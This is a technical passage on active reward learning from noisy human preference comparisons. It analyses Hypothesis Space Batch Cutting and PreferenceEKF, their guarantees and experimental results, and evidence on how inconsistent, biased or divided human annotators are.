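Xie and colleagues call their method Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting. It never describes the surviving set directly. It stores the answers, and uses a small *ensemble* of networks as samples of the set. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Find M = 16 networks that belong to the surviving set. In the first iteration, these are random networks.
2. Let the simulated robot plan movements that score well on the average reward of the 16 networks, and store the movements. Early in training, half of the plans include random disturbances, which makes the movements more varied.
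3. Pair a random segment of a new movement with a random segment of a stored one, and check how far the networks disagree about the pair. Repeat until there are N = 10 pairs with enough disagreement.
4. Ask the person about all ten pairs.
5. Give each candidate one vote for every answer that it predicts correctly, and keep the candidates with enough votes.

The disagreement score in step 3 is

4n⁺n⁻ / M²

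where n⁺ networks prefer the first segment and n⁻ prefer the second. (The paper prints N, its symbol for the batch size, in place of M.) The score is 0 if all the networks agree and 1 if they split evenly. The method only asks about pairs that score above 0.75, which means at least five of the 16 networks on each side, because a split of four to twelve gives exactly 0.75. This is a rough form of halving. If the surviving set splits evenly over a pair, 16 independent samples pass the test 92% of the time. If only a tenth of the set disagrees with the rest, they pass it less than 2% of the time.

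The number of votes required in step 5 depends on the *conservativeness level* γ, the largest share of false answers that the designer expects in any batch. A candidate stays if it has at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down. For example, when N = 10, a candidate needs eight votes if γ = 0.2. If γ = 0, it needs all ten, which is the same as plain elimination.

Step 1 is the hardest to carry out because a network is either in the surviving set or not, which gives an optimiser no direction for improving one that fails. Xie and colleagues replace each yes-or-no step with a smooth S-shaped curve and multiply the resulting scores for all batches. They then improve the 16 networks by gradient ascent, starting from the previous ensemble. Finally, they remove the networks that fail the exact rule and replace them with slightly altered copies of those that pass.

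The 16 networks are therefore not a random sample of the surviving set. They may all come from one part of it, and copies among them make the ensemble understate the uncertainty. A region the ensemble misses stays in the surviving set, because the stored answers define that set, but the method doesn't choose questions to test it. Each search also starts from the previous ensemble, so later searches may never return to that region.

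### What the vote protects

When γ is zero, a single false answer permanently eliminates the true reward, as the first section explained. In a second lemma, Xie and colleagues prove that for positive γ, the true reward is never eliminated if at most γN answers in each batch are false. The true reward predicts every correct answer, so it always has at least (1 − γ)N votes. The false answers can be anywhere in the batch, and the system doesn't have to identify them. Xie and colleagues call the method "error agnostic" in their conference slides for this reason, but it still needs a limit on the number of errors in each batch.

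In the simulations, this limit always holds when γ equals the false rate, because a fixed share of the answers is flipped in every batch. At a false rate of 20%, every batch of ten has exactly two false answers. If a person erred independently 20% of the time, the number of false answers would vary between batches and would exceed two in 32% of them. The table shows how often the true reward would survive. The last column gives the share of candidates that would survive one batch if their predicted answers were random.

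| γ | Votes required | Truth survives 1 batch | 10 batches | 120 batches | Guessing candidates that survive 1 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 68% | 2% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 88% | 28% | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 97% | 72% | 2% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 46% | 62% |

Xie and colleagues used 120 batches for a walking robot with 20% false answers. Setting γ to the average error rate is therefore far too optimistic, and even γ = 0.5 eliminates the true candidate in more than half of such sessions. A higher γ also slows elimination. At γ = 0.5, it takes about six batches to remove as many candidates that predict no better than chance as one batch removes at γ = 0.2.

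Larger batches would help more than a larger γ, because the share of false answers varies less in a large batch. With a single batch of 100 answers and γ = 0.3, the true reward survives 99.4% of the time, while only about one guessing candidate in 25,000 does. With ten batches of ten and γ = 0.5, the true reward survives only 94% of the time, and almost one guessing candidate in a hundred also survives. However, questions in a single batch cannot build on each other's answers. Xie and colleagues found that batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave similar results at a false rate of 20%, but their simulation fixed the share of false answers in each batch, so it could not show the advantage of larger batches.

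### When a batch has too many false answers

If three of the ten answers in a batch are false and γ is 0.2, the true reward has seven votes, and the elimination step removes it permanently. Other candidates close to it may survive. In the coffee example, the true angle is 30°. If one of the false answers concerns a cut at 32°, a candidate at 33° predicts that answer. If none of the other nine cuts lies between 30° and 33°, the candidate also predicts the seven correct answers, so it has eight votes and stays. The robot would behave almost the same with this candidate as with the true reward. If all three false answers concern cuts beyond 60°, a candidate has to be at least 30° from the true angle to gain a vote, and it loses a vote for every correct answer about a cut in between.

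The damage thus depends on which comparisons are answered wrongly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes are most common on near-ties, and these leave close substitutes for the true reward, though mistakes about clear cases may eliminate those too. A neural network probably has more close substitutes than a single angle does, because it can change its prediction for one pair of movements while changing little else. But no theorem limits how far the surviving candidates are from the true reward once it has been eliminated.

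Even when the true reward survives, the lemma doesn't limit how bad the other survivors can be. A network that has memorised every answer, including the false ones, gets ten votes in every batch, so no cut can remove it. The surviving set will therefore seldom become empty, which is what would reveal a mistake.

The good results below therefore depend on which survivors the optimiser finds, and the smoothed score probably affects this. Once a network has enough votes, the curve is nearly flat, so fitting the last two answers barely improves the score. The curve for a single answer is also nearly flat when the network's prediction strongly contradicts that answer. Under Bradley–Terry training, by contrast, the answers that contradict a network most strongly also have the most influence on its parameters. This difference may explain more of the method's robustness than the lemma does.

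### A bound on the number of questions

Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of answers needed, for the case where all answers are correct. To find a reward that mispredicts at most a share ε of comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method needs on the order of

ζ · (d·ln ζ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ)) · ln(1/ε)

answers. Here d is the VC dimension from the third section. The new quantity, ζ, is the *disagreement coefficient*. To compute it, take all candidates that mispredict at most a share ρ of comparisons. Find the share of comparisons on which at least two of these candidates disagree, and divide it by ρ. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any ρ.

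In the coffee example with random cuts, the candidates that mispredict at most 1% of comparisons lie within 0.9° of the truth on either side. They disagree only about cuts in this range, which is 2% of all cuts, so ζ is 2. At the other extreme, if a network can change its prediction for any small group of comparisons without affecting the rest, then for every comparison, at least two of the networks that mispredict at most 1% of comparisons disagree. In that case ζ is 100, or 1/ε for a general ε, and the bound is no better than the one for random questions, which is of order d/ε up to logarithmic factors.

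The proof resembles the one for A². The true reward is among the survivors, so a survivor can be wrong only inside the disagreement region. If a batch is large enough, any candidate that correctly predicts every answer in the batch is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(2ζ) of that region. By the definition of ζ, the remaining candidates then disagree on a region with at most half the previous probability, so the number of batches grows only with ln(1/ε).

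The theorem requires each batch to have on the order of ζ·d·ln ζ answers, plus a smaller term. Xie and colleagues give no value of ζ for their networks. But the VC dimension of an ordinary network is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters, so a batch would probably need more than 100,000 answers, whereas the experiments use ten. The argument also requires comparisons drawn at random from the disagreement region of a fixed distribution, but the algorithm creates new movements with its current ensemble and keeps only pairs that split the ensemble well.

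The proof doesn't extend to false answers either, because it relies on every survivor predicting the whole batch correctly. With γ = 0.2, a survivor can predict two answers wrongly in every batch. Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more questions, since each cut removes less, but they have no bound for this case.

### Results in six control tasks

In a preprint, Xie and colleagues report tests on six simulated tasks. In two of them, a robot hand turns a cube or a model of a rabbit to a given orientation. In the other four, a cart swings up a pole and balances it, a two-legged walker moves forward, a humanoid stands up from the ground, and a four-legged robot rises onto its back feet. A program with a known reward answered the preference questions, with some of its answers flipped at random. Each result is an average over five runs.

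The baseline comes from PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel. It trains three networks on all the answers so far with the Bradley–Terry model, and also asks about pairs on which the networks disagree. The table shows how the resulting behaviour scored under the true reward. The score in brackets is the same controller's score when it used the true reward.

| Task | Method | 0% false | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
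|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (148.6) | Baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walker (472.9) | Baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid (210.1) | Baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With error-free answers, the two methods perform about equally well on Cartpole and Walker. The baseline is slightly ahead on Cartpole, but by less than the variation between runs. When 30% of answers are false, batch cutting still reaches 88% of the best score on Walker and 75% on Cartpole, compared with 59% and 29% for the baseline. The humanoid results are less clear, because batch cutting scores higher with 10% false answers than with none, which can only be chance, and both methods stay far below the best score even without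 errors.

In the other three tasks, scores are negative and a value closer to zero is better:

| Task | True reward | Baseline, 0% | Batch cutting, 0% | Baseline, 20% | Batch cutting, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Rabbit | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| Four-legged robot | −31 | −62 | −44 | −101 | −76 |

The caption of the learning curves for these tasks gives the rate of false answers as 10%, but the results table and the list of settings both give 20%, which is almost certainly right. For the cube and the rabbit, batch cutting did better with 20% false answers than the baseline did with none, so its advantage in these tasks can't come only from tolerating errors.

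Some of that advantage may come from the size of the ensemble. The robot acts on the average of 16 networks with batch cutting and of three with the baseline, and averaging more networks cancels more of their individual mistakes. Batch cutting also had γ set to the actual rate of false answers, while the baseline was given no information about them. A Bradley–Terry model that allows for a fixed share of random errors would have been a fairer comparison. Xie and colleagues describe several recent methods for learning from false preferences, including one that trains a second model to filter them out, but the preprint doesn't test any of these methods.

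The scores also understate the effect of the errors, because the settings allow more questions when answers can be false. The limit rises from 500 to 800 for Cartpole, from 800 to 1,200 for Walker, and from 1,000 to 1,500 for the humanoid. People answered far fewer questions in the user studies described earlier.

Another test varied γ for Walker while the actual false rate stayed at 20%. Performance dropped considerably with γ = 0, but with γ = 0.3 it was about as good as with the correct value. This supports setting γ somewhat too high, as with the threshold rule's assumed error rate. It is weak evidence about people whose error rate varies from batch to batch, because no batch exceeded the limit when γ was 0.2 or 0.3. In a separate test with error-free answers, asking only about pairs with high disagreement made learning faster.

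### Tracking a distribution instead of a set

The main alternative is again Bayesian updating, which is difficult for networks because the posterior covers thousands of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes PreferenceEKF, a method that makes this manageable. It uses an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool in robotics for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Here the unknown quantity is the network's parameters, and each answer is a measurement. The filter keeps a normal distribution over the parameters, made up of a best estimate and a matrix that describes the uncertainty around it.

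The uncertainty matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, the size in most of their experiments, has 5,377 parameters, so the matrix would have 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the network vary in only 200 directions:

θ = θ* + A·z

The vector z has 200 entries, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. Both θ* and A come from training the network on eight initial answers and saving 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. The last snapshot is θ*, and A contains the main directions in which the snapshots vary.

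After that, the filter processes the answers one at a time without returning to earlier ones. It adds a little uncertainty before each update, so the uncertainty never reaches zero. To choose a question, the system draws 100 networks from the distribution and searches a pool of 150,000 comparisons for the one with the highest information gain.

In this scheme, the choice of subspace eliminates candidates, but answers never do. All networks that can't be written as θ* + A·z are permanently excluded before the first chosen question. Zhou and Biyik rely on evidence that good solutions usually exist in a much smaller space than the full set of parameters. In one test task, enough random directions worked about as well as directions from the snapshots, so the exact choice may not matter much.

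The filter changes its estimate very little when an answer contradicts a confident prediction. It approximates the Bradley–Terry curve by a straight line at the current estimate, with a slope proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers. Suppose only one parameter is unknown, the reward difference changes by 2 per unit of that parameter, and both the parameter and the answers have a variance of 0.07, the value that Zhou and Biyik use. If p is 50%, an answer moves the estimate by 0.2. If the filter is 99% sure and the answer contradicts it, the estimate moves by only 0.02. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the second answer would produce a gradient about twice as large as the first.

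An isolated false answer to a clear comparison therefore does little harm, much as in batch cutting. But the filter is slow to correct a wrong estimate when its computed uncertainty is low. It also treats all answers as equally noisy. The variance of a yes-or-no answer at an exact tie is 0.25, so a noise variance of 0.07 is too low for near-ties by a factor of more than three. Zhou and Biyik report that the method is sensitive to all of its noise settings.

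### What the filter gains

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF in 12 simulated tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot movements, with 12 runs each. They compared it with four other methods: an ensemble of five networks, *dropout* (which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble), a *Laplace approximation* (which fits a normal distribution around a trained network), and a slow sampling method applied only to the network's last layer. With each method, they asked 60 questions after the eight initial answers. The simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, and about 5% to 15% were wrong.

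The score was the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over the session. PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, the Laplace approximation by 0.21 and dropout by 0.25, all with p < 0.001. Its lead of 0.01 over the sampling method was not significant (p = 0.064), but it completed a run in 12 minutes, while the sampling method took 780. It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble. Much of the difference in speed is because the other methods retrain on all earlier answers after each new one.

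PreferenceEKF scored only 0.01 higher with chosen questions than with random ones (p = 0.077), while the ensemble scored 0.12 higher. PreferenceEKF with random questions would still have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. Its advantage therefore comes almost entirely from how it learns from an answer. With 200 unknown directions and 60 answers, almost any comparison may still be informative, unlike in the coffee example, which has only one unknown angle.

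The better predictions did not produce better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned rewards, all five methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of robots trained on the true reward. Wilde and colleagues found the same in their driving task.

These results can't be compared directly with those of batch cutting. PreferenceEKF learned from 68 answers about recorded movements, with errors mostly when the two options were nearly tied. Batch cutting used hundreds of answers about movements it generated itself, and errors could occur on any comparison. Neither paper tests the other's method. Batch cutting seems better suited to a high rate of random errors, at least if the designer can limit the number of errors in each batch, and PreferenceEKF to short sessions in which most clear comparisons get correct answers.

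Zhou and Biyik also tested the methods on answers that an earlier project had collected from many human annotators. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a normal distribution can't represent because it has only one peak. An ensemble can represent several peaks, but it also did poorly. All five methods assume that the answers come from one reward, so no candidate is the true one if the annotators really disagree.

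## Do the guarantees hold for the errors people actually make?

The proofs in the earlier sections make assumptions about the person's answers, and annotators who want different things violate one of them. The threshold rule is safe if:

1. each new answer is false with probability at most η, whatever the earlier answers were,
2. the designer knows such an η, and it is below one half,
3. all the answers come from one reward, which doesn't change during the session, and
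4. this reward is among the candidates.

Likelihood-based confidence sets require the right error formula instead of the first two conditions. A² requires neither the formula nor those conditions, but it protects the candidate that best predicts the person's answers, which may not be their actual reward.

### Errors that persist when the system asks again

Suppose a person gets 20% of comparisons wrong. If her errors are independent, the majority of five answers to the same comparison is wrong 5.8% of the time. But she may misread a pair in the same way every time, perhaps because the camera angle hides how close the cup comes to the laptop. The majority is still wrong for 20% of pairs in that case, even though five identical answers look like strong evidence.

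Such persistent errors violate the first condition, because after one false answer, the next answer to the same question will also be false. In the seven-cut search from the third section, waiting for a lead of three kept the risk of losing the true angle below 1% at an error rate of 10%. With persistent errors the risk is 52%, the same as if the system had asked each question once.

A system can instead ask about different comparisons that test nearly the same thing. The coffee robot could use cuts at 43°, 44°, 45°, 46° and 47° rather than asking about 45° five times. The threshold proof doesn't require repeated questions, so it still applies if mistakes on different comparisons are independent. But a bad camera angle would probably affect the answers to all five, so those mistakes would not be independent.

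Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee for persistent errors. Their system ranks n objects with known positions in d-dimensional space, and asks only about pairs whose order can't be inferred from earlier answers. Without errors, it needs on the order of d·log n answers on average, while choosing questions at random would require asking about almost all pairs. The version for persistent errors decides each open pair by a vote over other comparisons. For instance, if a person prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A over B, even if the person always misjudges A and B when comparing them directly. This version needs on the order of d·log² n answers and finds a ranking that is probably approximately correct.

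### How often people contradict themselves

Asking someone the same question again measures how many of their errors vary from one asking to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two chatbot responses to their own questions, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

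If each answer is independently false with probability η, two answers agree with probability (1 − η)² + η². Agreement of 68% corresponds to an error rate of 20%, and the rates for the two subgroups are 15% and 29%. These rates may be too high, because a switch to "about the same", which participants could also choose, counted as a change. With only 75 pairs, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%.

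In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants they analysed completed three to five sessions, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own most frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. This measure overstates people's consistency. Someone who answered the same comparison six times by tossing a coin would, on average, depart from their own most frequent answer only 34% of the time.

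Participants were less consistent on comparisons that their own fitted weights scored as nearly tied, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. An earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also linked inconsistency to how difficult people found a comparison. In the larger study, people who took more features into account were also less consistent. The proof needs a limit on the error rate that holds for the particular person and for the hardest comparison the system will ask about, so an average error rate isn't a safe value for η.

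Repeating a question can't reveal an error that someone makes every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She passes every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developer meant. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ratings of how alike two responses are. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, yet agreement between annotators was weak, at 0.37 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

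### How often annotators agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of model responses. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the 50 participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's public collection only 56% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each conversation turn and all agreed on about a quarter of the turns, but they had more than two labels to choose from.

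If all the experts shared one reward and made independent errors, agreement of 71% would mean an error rate of 17%. The same agreement could arise without any errors if the experts wanted different things. A higher threshold protects the true reward only in the first case, because experts who want different things have no single true reward.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71% as a practical upper limit on how well any model trained on these labels can predict them, but the limit could be higher. If the experts share a reward and err 17% of the time, a model that predicted answers perfectly from that reward would match 83% of an expert's answers, because only the expert's side of the comparison would contain errors.

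### Errors that lean one way

Suppose someone wants accurate responses and doesn't care about length, but longer responses impress her while she reads. The true candidate values only accuracy, and a rival values length as well. The two disagree when the shorter response is slightly more accurate. If she picks the longer one in 60% of these cases, she errs more than half the time, and the true candidate accumulates an average of 0.2 more errors per disagreement than the rival.

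With a threshold of four, the system discards the true candidate after about 20 disagreements. A threshold of 19, which suits an error rate of 40%, only delays this to about 95. Taking the majority of five fresh answers makes the problem worse, because the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Reweighting doesn't help either, because more answers shift more weight to the wrong reward. After 100 disagreements, a Bayesian system that assumes an error rate of 10% would typically put the odds against the true candidate at about 10^19 to 1.

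Her overall error rate can still look harmless, because if one random pair in twenty is of this kind, the bias adds only three percentage points. But an active system looks for comparisons on which the candidates disagree, so it will ask about these pairs far more often. A² would also keep the rival, because the rival predicts her answers better.

A designer who suspects this bias can show her only pairs of equal length. The entry for length in ψ is then zero, so length can't sway the answers, and the threshold proof applies again to the other weights. However, the system then learns nothing about whether she wants longer responses. Pairs of different lengths wouldn't reveal this either, because wanting longer responses and being swayed by length produce the same answers.

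Ghafouri and colleagues found errors that skew in one direction in a collection of harm ratings from 0 to 100. Annotators who contradicted themselves more than the median annotator gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But wording also affected the ratings. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for the same thing in different words.

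Wu tested which errors do the most harm by reversing 30% of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing the clearest pairs left the reward largely intact, while reversing the closest pairs almost destroyed it. The earlier finding that mistakes on near-ties do little damage can still hold, because a person who can't tell two options apart is wrong about half the time, so her mistakes partly cancel out. Wu's reversals made every answer on the close pairs wrong, which is an extreme form of bias.

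### How wrong the model of the person can be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much a small mistake in the error model can distort a reward learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. They first show that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The distance between the two rewards can exceed 70% of the maximum. But the proof constructs this person artificially, by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

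Their second result excludes such cases by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the model's error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

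The same argument seems to work for comparisons. Suppose two responses differ only in length, by one unit. The true weight on length is zero, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split, but the person picks the longer response 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.020 and c is 0.24, so the bound on the error in the weight is 0.41. Fitting the model to the person's answers would give a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which is just under the bound.

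A moderate bias therefore leads to a moderate error, at least when the system fits one set of weights to all the answers. In elimination, the surviving set shrinks toward the same shifted weights and excludes the true ones once it is narrower than the shift. With several features, c can be very small if the comparisons hardly vary in some direction. A small bias could then cause a large error in that direction, which is another reason to use varied questions.

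In experiments with simulated biases and with demonstrations from ten people, Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model approached the real behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a standard model of noisy choice impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because she does not see the larger one further away, and a robot that assumes she sees both will misjudge what she wants.

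*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two learning methods, one of them PEBBLE, on comparisons from simulated teachers with different faults. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one follows the Bradley–Terry model, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, or call similar clips equal. Both methods did fairly well with correct answers but often poorly when answers could be wrong.

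Each teacher has only one fault, and the mistakes made at a 10% rate are independent, so these teachers fit the proofs better than the human data from 2025 and 2026 do. The teacher that favours the end of a clip is a harder case because it has no random noise and repeats the same mistake however often the system asks. It gives an event 20 steps before the end only 12% as much weight as one at the end.

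### When no candidate fits

Suppose the woman with the coffee robot wants the cup at least 20 centimetres from the laptop and otherwise cares only about its distance from her. No weighted sum of the two distances expresses this. When ψ = (1, −1), she prefers the first path if only the second brings the cup within 20 centimetres of the laptop, but she prefers the second path if both keep the cup at least that far away.

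Under plain elimination, the two answers together would rule out every candidate. But a system that asks only about open comparisons never tests the same cut twice, so it ends with a narrow range of angles that depends on which paths it happened to show her.

The threshold rule can't produce an empty set, because it compares candidates with the leader, which always stays. The designer can check the leader's own error count instead. If the true reward is among the candidates and errs at most 10% of the time, the chance that it makes 18 or more errors in 100 answers is at most about 1%. The leader never has more errors than the true candidate, so if the leader has 18 or more, the assumed error rate or the list of candidates is probably wrong. This check needs no extra answers and is valid for actively chosen questions, as long as the designer fixes the number of answers in advance. It misses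 a strong, consistent bias, because the biased candidate predicts the answers well. It also fails for a neural network that can fit every answer.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* simulated people whose preferences followed decision trees, depended on combinations of features, or used features that the system couldn't see. The further these preferences were from a weighted sum, the smaller the advantage of active questions over random ones, and in some cases the advantage vanished.

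The same problem arises when the answers come from people with different rewards. Suppose 60% of the answers come from people at 30° and 40% from people at 60°, and nobody makes a mistake. On every cut between the two angles, the candidate at 30° gains an average of 0.2 over the candidate at 60°. With a threshold of four, the system will probably discard the candidate at 60° after about 20 such answers, and nothing in the surviving set will show that 40% of the answers came from people who want something else. If the groups are equally large, the lead moves up or down at random and reaches four on one side after 16 answers on average, so the reward that survives is random.

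The designer can avoid this by keeping a separate set of surviving weights for each person, but each person then has to answer enough questions to narrow their own set. In the kidney study, models trained on one participant's answers predicted that participant better than a language model trained on everyone's answers. The individual models were a different kind of model from the language model, so pooling the answers may not explain the whole difference. Ghafouri and colleagues add that separate rewards are appropriate only if people have different values. If people just interpret the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

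One person's reward can also change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and found that agreement between a person's models declined slightly as the time between sessions grew. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and models were both stable. Some participants relied more and more on their most important feature. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, but we can't tell which from the comparisons alone.

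In the simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, active questioning with five features usually recovered from a change of preferences within about 20 answers. With ten features and a late or drastic change, it did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse. Neither method tested deletes candidates, and a system that does might already have discarded the weights that match the person's new preferences.

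### Remedies and what they cost

According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), collections of human preferences rarely allow the answer "about equal", because it seems to convey nothing useful about the pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allowed it, and 18% of the judgements kept for analysis were "about equal". In simulations with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got better results from teachers who could call two clips equal or skip a pair than from one who always gave the correct preference. *Asking Easy Questions* had also found fewer wrong answers when "about equal" was an option.

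The "about equal" option can also restore the limit on η that near-ties violate. Suppose a person follows the Bradley–Terry model but says "about equal" whenever |w·ψ| is below 1. Her other answers are then wrong at most 27% of the time, so a threshold of 8 is enough with 100 candidates and δ = 0.05. The proof still holds if the system counts "about equal" as no answer. However, the option reduces precision. If the woman in the coffee example had weights five times as large and the trades kept their original size, she would say "about equal" to every cut between 19° and 39°. Larger trades would narrow this range.

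Discarding weak preferences afterwards is less useful. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained only on "much better" answers, which left 291 of 821 judgements. At the error rates estimated above, the threshold rule needs about seven strong answers to discard a rival. Since about 60% of the repeated pairs had a strong preference at first, getting seven strong answers means collecting about 12 in total, compared with 10 if the system uses them all.

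As the third section showed, setting the limit on η too high requires extra answers but keeps the guarantee. But no limit below one half protects against a bias like the one towards length.

**Estimating the noise.** The designer can repeat some questions and calculate η from how often the answers agree. To keep the guarantee, she has to use the upper end of the estimated range for η and divide δ between the estimate and the elimination. With 68% agreement over 75 repeats, the upper end was 31%. The repeats should include the hardest questions and be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers. Keswani and colleagues also changed the order of the patients and their features each time. The guarantee still covers only errors that people make afresh each time they answer, not ones they repeat consistently.

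**Restoring candidates.** A system can keep counting errors for discarded candidates and readmit any whose count returns to within the threshold of the leader's. This requires more computation but no more answers, and it can't weaken the guarantee, since it only adds candidates to the surviving set. It achieves little by itself, because questions chosen to separate the survivors rarely help a discarded candidate. Suppose the true angle is 30°, the survivors all lie above 45°, and one question in ten is random. One random cut in six falls between 30° and 45°, so the system asks such a question about once in every 60. At an error rate of 10%, a true candidate exactly at the threshold returns after about 75 questions on average.

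If the person has really changed her mind, giving recent answers more weight can bring her new reward back faster. Keswani and colleagues consider this suitable for real changes of mind but not for random noise. The threshold proof doesn't cover this weighting, because in the proof every answer counts equally.

**Held-out comparisons.** The designer can set aside randomly chosen comparisons and check how many of the answers the learned reward predicts. However the system learned the reward, with 200 held-out answers Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most nine percentage points above the measured one. But the check only measures how well the reward predicts this person's answers, so it can't detect a bias that affects all of them.

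The check can also miss damage that matters. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, far too small a drop to detect with 200 answers. With about 16% reversed, the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses had halved for the smaller of two reward models.

Asking people to confirm their choices is no substitute. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choice. In 200 of the trials, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and many justified a choice they had not made.
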